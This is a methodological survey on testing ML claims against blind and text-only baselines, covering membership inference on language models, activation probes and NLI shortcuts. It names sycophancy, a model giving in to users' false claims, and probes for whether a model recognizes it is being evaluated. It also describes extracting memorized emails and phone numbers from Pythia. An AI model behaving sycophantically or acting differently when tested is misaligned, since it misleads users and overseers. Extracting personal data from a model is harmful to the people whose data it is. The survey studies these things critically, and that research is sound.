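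So Miller and colleagues are right that some metrics can hide real differences, but that doesn't mean the deep models are better than every simple alternative. For example, scoring only the genes that respond leaves out the rest, as Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze point out, so it can't penalize a model for predicting changes where there are none. A baseline that can't distinguish perturbations will also always lose on a metric that measures only how well a model distinguishes them. A simple model that receives the perturbation is a harder test for the deep models. In the *PerturBench* experiment, a small network that adds a learned drug effect to the state of the control cells scored 0.15 on the ranking metric, slightly better than SAMS-VAE. On unseen pairs of genes in *VCBench* (2026), the same kind of baseline was among the best at predicting the direction of changes.

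*Where Simple Baselines Fail* offers a compromise. Across nine datasets, simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations but did badly on about 30%. On that 30%, scGPT, GEARS and another deep model were better than the baselines at predicting which genes respond and in which direction, but not at predicting the size of the response. An average over all the perturbations would hide this advantage. But selecting cases where a baseline did badly favors any other model, as in the previous section's benchmarks, which kept only questions that models had failed without the image. Using some of the cells to choose the difficult perturbations and the rest to compare the models would reduce the effect of noise on this selection.

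The strongest competitor may be a random forest rather than a deep or linear model. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi et al., 2026) compared eight methods on six datasets. The best overall was a random forest using features from Gene Ontology, the database GEARS also uses. Knowing what a gene does therefore seems useful for predicting its effects, but GEARS's graph network doesn't seem to be the best way to use that knowledge. Every method ran with default settings, which could have put the neural networks at a disadvantage.

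They also found a serious flaw in precision, one of the newer metrics. Many models predict a single expression profile for each perturbation, and the evaluation code copies it many times to match the number of real cells. The code then runs a significance test to decide which genes the model predicts will change. Because the copies don't vary, tiny differences look significant. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, the test statistic is about 7.6 times too large, and 67.1% of all predictions tested counted as significant. Increasing the number of genes scored from 50 to the maximum changed the winner on precision in 86.7% of comparisons, compared with at most a third on the other three metrics.

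A different kind of simple baseline applies when the perturbation is known but the cell line is new. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, represent each perturbation by a short list of numbers shared by all cell lines, then fit a separate set of weights for the new line from the perturbations already measured there. This linear model beat existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge. Its success shows that the task doesn't need a deep network, but not that a model can ignore how the perturbation and the cell line combine, because the linear model includes that combination.

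## Detectors of training data, model states and machine-written text

Some detectors are built to find out something about a language model, such as whether it was trained on a certain book or whether it recognizes that a prompt comes from a test. These detectors use the model's outputs or internal activations, which depend on the input text. If the texts in a detector's two classes differ in wording, the detector can separate them by wording alone, regardless of what the model has memorized or recognized.

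The control is a blind baseline, which classifies the same text without using the model being studied. If word counts separate the classes as well as the detector does, the detector's score is not evidence about that model. Detectors of machine-written text are usually claimed to recognize wording, so their blind baseline uses only the formatting.

### Was this text in the training set?

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a model trained on a particular text. People use it to look for copyrighted books in training data, to check whether benchmark questions leaked into it and to measure privacy risks. Researchers call the detectors "attacks" because of the privacy risks. A simple attack calculates the model's average loss on the text:

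L = −(1/n) Σ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave each token given the earlier ones. A low loss means the model predicted the text well, perhaps because it had trained on it. Formulaic writing also has a low loss, so newer attacks use adjusted scores, such as the loss averaged over only the least predictable tokens.

To test an attack, researchers need texts they know to be members or non-members of the training set. Traditionally, they split a dataset at random and train a model on one part. The two parts then differ only by chance, so a blind baseline has an expected AUROC of 0.5. But training a large language model just for this is very expensive, and many developers don't disclose their training data. Many researchers have therefore collected texts after a model's release, using texts from sources the model probably trained on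 as members and texts published in the same sources after its training cutoff as non-members.

A classifier can then predict a text's label from its age. WikiMIA, a popular dataset of this kind, takes its members from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and its non-members from pages from 2023 onward. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, separated the two without using a language model. Their first rule labels a text a member if the latest date in it falls before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, this rule identified 52.3% of the members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A bag-of-words classifier trained on 80% of the texts identified 94.7% of the members in the rest.

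They ran the same kind of test on seven other datasets. Some of the figures below are the share of members identified at a low false positive rate, which matters when an accusation has to be reliable. At a false positive rate of 1%, random guessing would identify 1% of members.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
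| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all articles against one month | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

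Three of the eight differences are below one percentage point, so they are closer to ties than to wins. The type of blind baseline also varies by dataset, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild some datasets that weren't public, including Gutenberg. These limitations matter little for their main point, because only matching a blind baseline doesn't establish that an attack detects membership.

They go further and describe the attacks as "worse than chance". "Chance" here means the blind baseline, since the attacks clearly beat random guessing. The results also don't show that the attacks fail, because an attack could detect membership quite well and still lose on WikiMIA to a classifier that recognizes the year.

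BookMIA contains short passages from books. The members come from books that GPT-3 had memorized, and the non-members come from books first published in 2023 or later. Because several passages can come from one author, a word-count classifier may recognize names and characters from its training passages. When Das and colleagues put all of each author's passages in either the training set or the test set, the blind baseline's AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.803.

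That is still far above chance but below the best attack's 0.880. The attack doesn't learn word weights from labeled passages, so it doesn't benefit from shared authors, and 0.803 is probably the fairer figure for the baseline. The attack may therefore detect some membership on BookMIA, which wouldn't be surprising if GPT-3 had memorized the books. Its higher score could also reflect the date of the writing, if the attack detects that better than word counts can.

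One arXiv dataset has a narrower gap in time. Its members are all the articles in a large training collection, and its non-members are articles from March 2023, just after the collection ended. Older papers are easy to recognize from their citations. A rule that labels a paper as a member if it cites nothing from 2022 or later found 10.6% of the members with no false positives.

A later dataset takes its members only from February 2023. Even so, the March articles were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released on March 14, or "iccvfinalcopy", a command from the template of a conference whose deadline was March 8. These differences had little effect on the scores, though. The blind baseline found only 2.7% of members, and the best attack found 2.5%.

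**Outliers.** LAION-MI contains image captions. Its makers machine-translated the non-members' captions into English, then selected a subset in which members and non-members were hard to distinguish on average. But Das and colleagues found 8.9% of the members, at a false positive rate of 1%, by looking for rare words, phrases and characters that occur mostly in members.

A dataset may pass a blind test on AUROC but fail one at a low false positive rate, because AUROC is an average and can hide a small group of easily identified members. Suppose 10% of members contain a word that never occurs in non-members, and the other 90% are indistinguishable from non-members. The best possible AUROC is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55, which looks close to chance. But at a false positive rate of 1%, a blind baseline can find 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 10.9%, of the members.

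### Random splits and what remains

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found the same problem independently. They ran a bag-of-words classifier on six datasets that were collected after the models' release and that more than ten papers had used to evaluate attacks. The classifier often scored higher than the published attacks. They conclude, more cautiously than Das and colleagues, that nobody can attribute the attacks' scores on these datasets entirely to memorization. Their criticism also applies to their own work, since some of the data came from an earlier paper by Meeus.

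They discuss four ways to get a sounder test:

1. Use an open model whose developers published a random split of the data into training and test sets.
2. Insert unique random sequences into the training data.
3. Fine-tune a model on a random part of a smaller dataset.
4. Keep the texts collected afterwards, but correct for the differences between members and non-members.

The first is the simplest, and Das and colleagues also recommend it. It works for models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text with an official test set. The third tests whether an attack detects fine-tuning data, which may be easier or harder to detect than pretraining data. The fourth depends on finding all the important differences, and the arXiv and LAION-MI results show that some are easy to miss.

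The blind baseline is still necessary when the split is random. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) first confirmed that a bag of words nearly solves WikiMIA, with an AUROC of 0.970, and then tested MIMIR, a dataset based on the Pile's official training and test sets. A date rule scored only 0.556 on MIMIR, but a bag of words still scored 0.646.

Maricato treats MIMIR's members and non-members as identically distributed. If they were, the bag of words should score about 0.5. It scored 0.646, so unless that score is partly luck, the two classes differ in some way. One possible cause is a cleaning step that removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. Meeus and colleagues had warned that this step could make the classes differ.

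Suppose 30% of all documents contain a standard license text, and the cleaning removes every such document from the non-members. The license then identifies 30% of the members, and a blind baseline can reach 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65. The actual cause may be different, but a single difference in cleaning is enough to produce a score of this size.

Maricato's own attacks give a model the beginning of a document and sample several continuations. One attack measures how closely these continuations match the real one, and others measure how closely they match each other. Maricato tested whether adding these signals improved the blind baseline, a test similar to the conditional probing described earlier. The match with the real continuation added 0.009 to the AUROC (95% interval −0.009 to 0.024), and a combination of the other measures added 0.016 (−0.021 to 0.046). Neither gain is distinguishable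 from zero, although the second interval includes improvements of nearly 0.05.

A model may also have memorized a few documents even when the overall score is low. Maricato took 500 Pile training documents that contained an email address or phone number and gave Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on the Pile, the text just before the address or number. For 83 documents, the model produced the exact address or number within 32 attempts and did not also produce it after an unrelated text.

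The unrelated text rules out strings that the model produces everywhere, but not addresses that someone could guess from the right text, such as a person's name followed by their employer's domain. Repeating the test on documents outside the training data would show how often the model guesses an address this way. Phone numbers are harder to guess, and the model produced 19 of the 200.

### Probes and text-only baselines

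Probes face the same objection as membership attacks, because a model's activations contain a lot of information about the text it is processing. A probe that predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly could be relying on the question's length or the year it mentions. A probe's score should therefore be reported as its margin over the strongest text-only baseline, as Kazei does for every probe. In predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, will answer correctly, the probe is 12.4 points more accurate than always giving the most common label. The strongest text-only baseline is 10.0 points more accurate than the same guess, and the 2.4-point difference is within the variation between folds.

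The probe is more useful for predicting whether the model will refuse to answer or make something up when it doesn't answer correctly. On this task, it beats the text-only baselines by 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, another small model, but by only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is again within the variation between folds. Llama's probe does beat the baselines by 21 to 25 points at predicting correct answers on two other sets of questions. A gap found in one model or dataset may therefore not occur in another.

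The baseline should receive all the text the model had processed when the researchers recorded its activations. That is only the prompt if they recorded them before the model replied. If they recorded them afterwards, the text also includes the reply, which may already contain the answer.

Sycophancy is a good example. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees and the user pushes back. The reply is sycophantic if the model gives in. They trained a probe on activations from the end of the conversation and a TF-IDF baseline on the text of the replies. These are the AUROCs:

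| Model | Type of sycophancy | Probe | TF-IDF | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

The table shows gaps of 0.01 and 0.02 for Gemma, although the paper's text gives a range of 0.01 to 0.03. Each probe test set had only about 100 conversations, so differences this small are hard to tell from noise even after averaging over five random splits. Word counts do well because many sycophantic replies contain phrases like "You are absolutely right".

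GPT-5 assigned the labels by judging the text of each conversation, so a perfect reader could recover them without the activations. Llama's gap of 0.08 shows that the probe captures information that the word counts lack, but this could be the meaning of a whole sentence or something from earlier in the conversation. The gap isn't evidence of a hidden state that can't be inferred from the text. Baez and colleagues claim only that the probes capture at least a little more than surface wording.

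### Format mistaken for content

Benchmark prompts usually have a fixed layout, such as a question followed by lettered options, while everyday requests to a chatbot don't. A probe that separates the two may only detect the layout, even if its developers take its success as a sign that the model recognizes an evaluation.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this with all four combinations of context and format. The evaluation prompts came from three standard benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) and from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark. The deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, and a language model rewrote some of them as benchmark questions. The last two columns give the share of prompts that each version of the probe labeled as evaluations.

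| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three benchmarks | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual, first turn | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT, rewritten | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Standard training used only the three benchmarks and the original ShareGPT prompts, so context and format always matched. A rule based only on format would have produced 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, and the probe's results were almost identical. Devbunova had matched prompt lengths between the two training groups, so length is an unlikely explanation. Tone doesn't explain it either, because the probe labeled almost none of the ShareGPT prompts as evaluations when they had a formal, academic style but no benchmark layout.

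Some rewritten prompts included answers that the language model had added, and at first the probe labeled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations. After Devbunova removed these answers, the figure rose to about 94%, so the answers had masked part of the effect of format.

With paired training, the probe trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. Its error rate on new rewritten prompts was only 7.2%, and Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the underlying context.

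That conclusion is less secure than the first. The four groups have different sources, so the probe could have learned to recognize the style of MuTual or of the rewriting model. It labeled every prompt taken from the first turn of an ordinary dialogue as an evaluation, though such prompts contain little sign of one. A word-count classifier trained on the same groups would show how well style alone separates them, and testing on a source absent from training would be an even better check. The results also come from a single model, Llama-3.1-8B.

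### Probes that clearly beat word counts

The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* flag conversations in which an error could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training data, and a bag-of-words classifier labeled 88.9% of it correctly, using words like "crisis" for high stakes and "minor" for low stakes. On six outside datasets, including medical reports and conversations with tools, a probe averaged an AUROC of 0.916, and the best classifier based on word statistics did far worse.

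The probe had evidently learned something that carries over to new data better than the training set's vocabulary does. But the same information is available in the text. Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations the probe used, scored higher than the probe when the researchers asked it to judge the stakes. (The paper gives Llama's average as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another.) The probe's main advantage is that it takes far less compute to run. It still depends partly on single words. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency".

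Misleading wording is a more direct test. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song et al., 2026) uses probes on a model's activations before it replies to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. All three predictions have to be right, so random guessing gets 12.5% on balanced data. One of the text-only baselines uses sentence embeddings from E5, a separate pretrained model, which gives it some of the prior knowledge that word counts lack.

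| Test set | Probes on four models | Words and word pairs | With character sequences | E5 embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 920 ordinary requests | 92.5–94.8% | 83.3% | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| 220 misleading requests | 58.2–62.3% | 38.6% | 35.9% | 37.3% |

One misleading request mentions a report called "Current Stock", states how many cables it lists and asks for that number. The title suggests that the model needs live data, but the request already contains the answer. On requests like this, the probes beat the strongest baseline by about 20 to 24 points, compared with 7 to 9 points on ordinary ones.

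Requiring three correct predictions makes the gaps look larger. If errors on the three were independent, an overall accuracy of 86.0% would mean about 95.1% on each prediction, and Llama's 94.0% would mean about 98.0%. The 8-point gap would then be about 3 points per prediction.

The way the researchers made the misleading requests also favors the probes. GPT-5 wrote them, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked them, partly by predicting their labels. This probably selected requests that language models can label correctly but classifiers based on word counts can't. The probes also lost 30 to 34 points on these requests, so they rely partly on surface cues too.

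Choo and colleagues also claim that the activations contain information the models don't reliably express. When given four examples and asked for the same three labels, the models labeled only 54% to 69% of requests correctly. But a text-only baseline labeled 86.0% correctly without using any of these models. Most of the difference between the probes and the models' own answers may therefore come from the 1,600 labeled requests that the probes and baselines trained on. The researchers acknowledge that other prompts or training might let the models give the same labels.

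In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether their probes depend on telltale words. The probes classify steps in a model's written reasoning, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.849 for the better of two word-count baselines and 0.718 for one that used only the step's position. On steps that contained words typical of a different kind of step, the probe still scored 0.919.

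Telltale words in the step itself therefore can't explain the whole score. The activations also reflect the text before the step, which Jeong and colleagues found by preventing the model from using that text. The earlier reasoning might therefore explain some of the rest, and a word-count baseline that included it would be a stronger control.

### Machine-written text

A detector of machine-written text estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a document. The human and machine texts in a benchmark often come from different sources. If the human texts come from web pages that lost their layout and the machine texts keep their headings and lists, formatting alone can separate them. A detector can then score well without recognizing how language models use words, which is the ability its developers usually credit it with.

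Suppose a baseline that only counts headings, list markers and line breaks has an AUROC of 0.99 on such a benchmark. A perfect detector could improve on it by only 0.01, so a near-perfect score on the benchmark is no evidence that a detector uses wording.

Normalizing the text means giving both classes the same formatting, for example by removing list markers and replacing all line breaks with spaces. If this makes the baseline's features identical for every document, its AUROC falls to 0.5. Suppose a detector scores 0.99 on the original texts, 0.80 when researchers normalize only the test texts, and 0.95 when they also retrain it on normalized texts. The fall to 0.80 suggests that the original detector relied on formatting, though some of the fall may come from the unfamiliar input. The score of 0.95 shows that a detector can do well without the removed formatting.

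Fixed rules are safer for normalizing than a language model, because a model would make the human texts partly machine-written. Rules can still leave traces, since a list without its markers is still a series of short phrases and a longer document usually stays longer. A second baseline on document length and average sentence length, computed after normalizing, would reveal many of these traces.

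## Reading a tie, a gap or a weak baseline

Suppose a sentiment classifier that receives words in order gets 80% of a benchmark right, and a baseline that uses only word counts gets the same score. The tie means the benchmark score is no evidence that the classifier uses word order, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies on word counts either. Researchers have to test the classifier itself to find out what it relies on.

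### Tests to run after a tie

**Overlap of errors.** Two models that rely on the same cues should fail on the same items.

1. Record which test items each model gets right.
2. Calculate the share of items that both get right or both get wrong.
3. Compare this with the share expected by chance, using Cohen's kappa.

If each model is right on 80% of items and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 96%, then

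κ = (0.96 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.875

On 1,000 items, both models would be right on 780 and wrong on 180, and each would be right alone on only 20.

A kappa this high rules out the models succeeding on largely different items. It is weaker evidence that they work in the same way, because some items are hard for any model. Suppose 10% of the items have wrong labels, both models miss all of those, and their errors on the rest are independent. They would agree on about 82% of items, for a kappa of 0.44, without sharing any method. A second copy of the classifier, trained with a different random seed, is a useful reference. If the classifier agrees with this copy far more than with the baseline, it is probably doing something the baseline isn't.

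**Testing the baseline's output as a feature** works like the conditional probing described earlier, but uses the two models' predictions instead of features and activations.

1. Collect both models' probabilities on items that neither trained on.
2. On half of these items, fit one logistic regression to the baseline's log-odds alone and another to the log-odds of both models.
3. Subtract the second regression's log loss on the other half from the first's.

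In the example above, if the labels are balanced and each model gives only yes/no answers and errs equally often on both labels, the baseline's answers leave 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the label. Adding the classifier's answers removes 0.014 of those bits if the models agree on 96% of items, but 0.182 if their errors are independent. The classifier's accuracy is 80% in both cases, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal this difference. A large reduction in uncertainty shows that the classifier has information the baseline lacks, though that information could come from another shortcut.

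Researchers group the test items by the probability that the baseline gives to the correct label, then score the classifier separately on the items where the baseline is confidently right, unsure or confidently wrong. A classifier that follows the same cues as the baseline will do very badly on the confidently wrong items, while one that ignores those cues should do about equally well on all three groups if the items are equally difficult.

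Many of the items that the baseline gets confidently wrong are mislabeled. If half the labels in that group are wrong, a perfect yes/no classifier would score only 50% on it, so it is worth checking a sample of the labels by hand before drawing conclusions from a low score.

**Shuffling and retraining.** Shuffling a trained classifier's test inputs and training a new copy on shuffled inputs answer different questions, so the two results are most useful together:

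| Trained classifier on shuffled test inputs | New copy trained on shuffled inputs | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its score | Matches the original | The classifier hardly depends on order here, and the data don't require it |
| Loses accuracy | Matches the original | The data don't require order, but the classifier either uses it or copes badly with strange text |
| Loses accuracy | Scores lower | Order helps on these data, and the classifier probably uses it |

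The middle row is ambiguous because shuffled text can lower a classifier's accuracy just by being unfamiliar. An unchanged score after shuffling is more informative, since a classifier that needed the original order would have trouble matching its original score.

In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) ran a more extreme version of both tests. They reduced film reviews to their stop words (common words like "and", "of" and "the") and shuffled them. BERT trained on these remnants classified 68.7% of new ones correctly, where chance is 50%. BERT trained on full reviews classified 57.7% of the remnants correctly. The first result alone does not establish that ordinary BERT relies heavily on stop words, nor does the second alone establish that stop words carry little information about the label.

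**Minimally changed pairs.** The most direct test is to change the structure and see whether the answer changes with it. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that shouldn't affect the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip it. For a claim about structure, a sensitivity test works like this:

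1. Choose items that the baseline gets right.
2. Change only the structure, so that the correct label changes but the baseline's features don't.
3. Ask someone who doesn't know the intended label to label the new version.
4. Count a pair as correct only if the classifier gets both versions right.

A rule based on word counts can't correctly label both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" if their labels differ. If a classifier gets many such pairs right, it is using word order, however badly it does on other tests.

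Few natural sentences allow such a clean change. Most edits also add new words or grammar, which may themselves make a model fail. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested whether inference models answer "entailment" whenever two sentences share most of their words. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on HANS sentence pairs that have this overlap but a different correct answer, and 93.6% on pairs of the same kind from MultiNLI, its training dataset. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive, so the model's lower score on HANS partly reflects unfamiliar grammar. A set of changed pairs should therefore include controls that have the same new words or grammar but for which the shortcut gives the right answer.

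### Do models trained on flawed data ignore the context?

In natural language inference, a baseline that sees only the hypothesis can do well. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) used edited sentence pairs to test whether a model trained on both the premise and the hypothesis also ignores the premise. Their RoBERTa model scored 91% on SNLI when trained on both sentences and 70% when trained on the hypothesis alone.

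They selected items that either the hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model got right, and rewrote each premise to change the correct label. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise put the girl in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, and the new one put her in the Sahara, which entails it. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep its old answer and get nearly all the rewritten items wrong.

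RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI items right, and about 75% of another 300 from a related task, which asks whether a sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The bag-of-words model scored only 16% and 24.3% on the two sets, so the edits hadn't introduced new giveaway words that the model could use. RoBERTa was therefore using the premise on many items, even though its training data contained strong artifacts.

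The title's "but they don't" is too strong, though. Srikanth and Rudinger say accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The 73% average is also well below the 91% on the original test. Some of the drop may be due to debatable labels, since two people labeling the rewritten SNLI items had a kappa of 0.78, or about 85% agreement if the labels were balanced. Their conclusion is more careful than the title, calling partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" that can show a model might be ignoring the context but can't confirm that it is.

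Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the test to cover ten datasets. For each item that a model labels as entailment or contradiction, they replace the premise with a random one from another item. The two sentences are now unrelated, so the answer should change to neutral. They define the model's "attentiveness" as the share of its answers that change.

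On RTE, a small inference dataset, fine-tuned models changed 97% to 100% of their answers when the premise changed. On MultiNLI, they changed only 47% to 82%, so some models often gave the same answer whatever the premise was. The baselines didn't reliably predict how often models changed their answers. In reading comprehension, partial-input models scored 32 to 71 points higher than a baseline that always gives the most common answer, yet models with the full input changed more than 95% of their answers.

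Accuracy didn't predict attentiveness either. With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 became more accurate on MultiNLI, but its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%.

A model that checks only whether two sentences share words would easily pass the random-premise test, because randomly paired sentences rarely do. The test also assumes that random pairs are unrelated, but this was true of only 70% of the SNLI pairs that Elazar and colleagues checked, so they left SNLI out. SNLI's captions often describe "a man" or "a woman", and annotators treat these as the same person in both sentences.

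Random pairs may also be unfamiliar to the model. When Elazar and colleagues added such pairs to T5-large's training data, its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7% while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model may have learned to use the premise, or it may have learned only to answer "neutral" when the two sentences are unrelated, which it had little need to learn from MultiNLI. Rewritten premises like Srikanth and Rudinger's take more work to produce, but they are a better test of whether a model understands the relation between two sentences.

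### What a gap might come from

When the structured predictor scores clearly higher than the baseline, the gap could come from learning the intended regularity, but it could also come from pretraining, a more capable learner or a shortcut that the baseline can't use.

The same retraining test helps divide the gap. Suppose logistic regression on word counts scores 75% and a pretrained network scores 90%. If the same network scores 84% when trained and tested on shuffled text, then 9 of the 15 points don't require word order and come from pretraining or the better learner. Word order can explain at most the other 6 points, and possibly fewer if shuffling also makes the pretraining less useful.

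The main concern with a probe is how much it can learn by itself. Lee and Kondor warn that a very flexible probe may succeed because of this capacity rather than because of what the model's activations represent. A text-only baseline with an equally flexible classifier is a reasonable control.

Even the 6 points that seem to depend on order could come from a shortcut. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built datasets that illustrate this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* Each input is a pair of number sequences, and one task is to say whether the first five numbers in one add up to more than the first five in the other. The datasets contain two planted shortcuts. One is a particular number that usually accompanies one label. The other depends on position, because the last numbers of the two sequences tend to match for one label and the second-to-last numbers tend to match for the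 other.

A bag of numbers can reveal the planted number but not which position matches, since one number occurs twice either way. A model could therefore beat a bag-of-features baseline by checking for the match, without adding anything up.

The researchers then trained BERT to avoid the planted number. One method, which gives less weight to examples containing that number, raised the share of predictions that followed the match from 61% to 90% on the addition task. On a harder task, which asks whether a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13, the share rose from 69% to 99.5%, while accuracy on data without the giveaways stayed at chance. Other training methods had smaller effects in some cases. The result shows that removing a known shortcut can make a model rely more on another that nobody is measuring.

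If a structured predictor outperforms the baseline, the next step is to strengthen the baseline, for example by adding counts of word pairs, the number of words two inputs share, or any other cue that seems likely to explain the gap. If the gap remains, researchers can use edited input pairs and data from new sources to test whether the predictor follows the intended regularity.

### A weak baseline does not clear a dataset

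A dataset can contain shortcuts even if the baseline scores no better than the label prior. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two artificial datasets to show why.

One dataset contains three copies of every SNLI item, one for each label, with the premise replaced by the name of the label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only model can't do better than one in three, because each hypothesis has every label equally often. A model given both sentences can score 100% by copying the premise.

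A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so their other dataset hides the label from both. They add one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and one to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the combination gives the label:

| Premise contains | Hypothesis contains B | Hypothesis contains D | Hypothesis contains F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
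| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so one code word alone gives no information about the label. When the code words are the entire input, hypothesis-only and premise-only baselines stay at chance, while a lookup table with nine entries classifies every example correctly.

A bag of words from both sentences would contain the whole code, but logistic regression still couldn't learn the table, just as it can't learn whether exactly one of two words occurs.

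Feng and colleagues then looked for a similar problem in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.10%, and they treated the items it missed as "hard", following earlier work. Another BERT, trained on the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise, scored 74.6%. BERT with both full sentences scored 88.28%. Adding the noun raised accuracy by 4.5 points, and the hypothesis-only model had missed 29.9% of the items, so they say the new model solves 15% of the hard ones.

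They consider the noun a trivial pattern because it looks useless to a person. In one example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying and the noun is "camera". Given the noun, the model changed its answer from entailment to contradiction, the correct label, apparently because children in captions that end in "camera" are usually smiling.

Their other example is less convincing. The hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys, and the noun is "train", from "toy train". Knowing that trains can be toys is a legitimate part of relating the sentences, so some of the 15% may not be shortcut learning. Even so, a model can use a small part of the premise, which a hypothesis-only baseline never receives, so items the baseline gets wrong may still be easy for the wrong reasons.

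SWAG, a benchmark for predicting what happens next in a described scene, illustrates the same risk. Its makers chose wrong answers that a set of simple classifiers, including partial-input ones, failed to distinguish from the right ones. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports that the best score was 59% when SWAG appeared and that BERT soon reached 86%. That doesn't prove BERT relied on shortcuts, but it shows that the simple classifiers' failure was a poor guide to how hard SWAG would be for a stronger model.

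### Should a single word carry any information?

All of these tests leave open which cues count as shortcuts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict answer for language understanding. They argue that no single word should give any information about the label, because the rest of the text can always change what the word contributes. "Amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, but "not amazing" and "amazingly dull" are negative. For a task with two labels, the condition is

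p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5

for every feature xᵢ, such as the presence of a particular word. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

They also model how real datasets come to violate it. Suppose the people making a dataset start with balanced examples, but whenever "amazing" appears in a negative one, they reject it with probability r and draw another. Among the remaining examples with the word, the share that are positive is

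1 / (2 − r)

This is 50% if r is 0, 67% if r is 0.5 and 100% if r is 1. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't reduce the bias. It only makes the bias easier to detect, as their test for artifacts shows:

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

Here n is the number of examples with the word and p̂ is the share of them with a given label. If p̂ is 55%, z is 1 for a word that occurs in 100 examples and 10 for one that occurs in 10,000. SNLI has three labels, so one third replaces 0.5 in the formula. On that dataset, the test flags many ordinary words, including "for", "to" and "near". A difference can be highly significant and still too small to matter, as with gaps between models.

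The main reply is that correlations between words and labels have different causes. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers tend to like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive label. But changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. He argues that we can tell these cases apart only by knowing the task, because the correlations look the same in the data.

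Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is how likely the label is to change if someone replaces a word. The probability of sufficiency is how likely the label is to appear if someone adds the word to an example with a different label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" in an inference task has high necessity but low sufficiency, so a model has to use it but mustn't rely on it alone.

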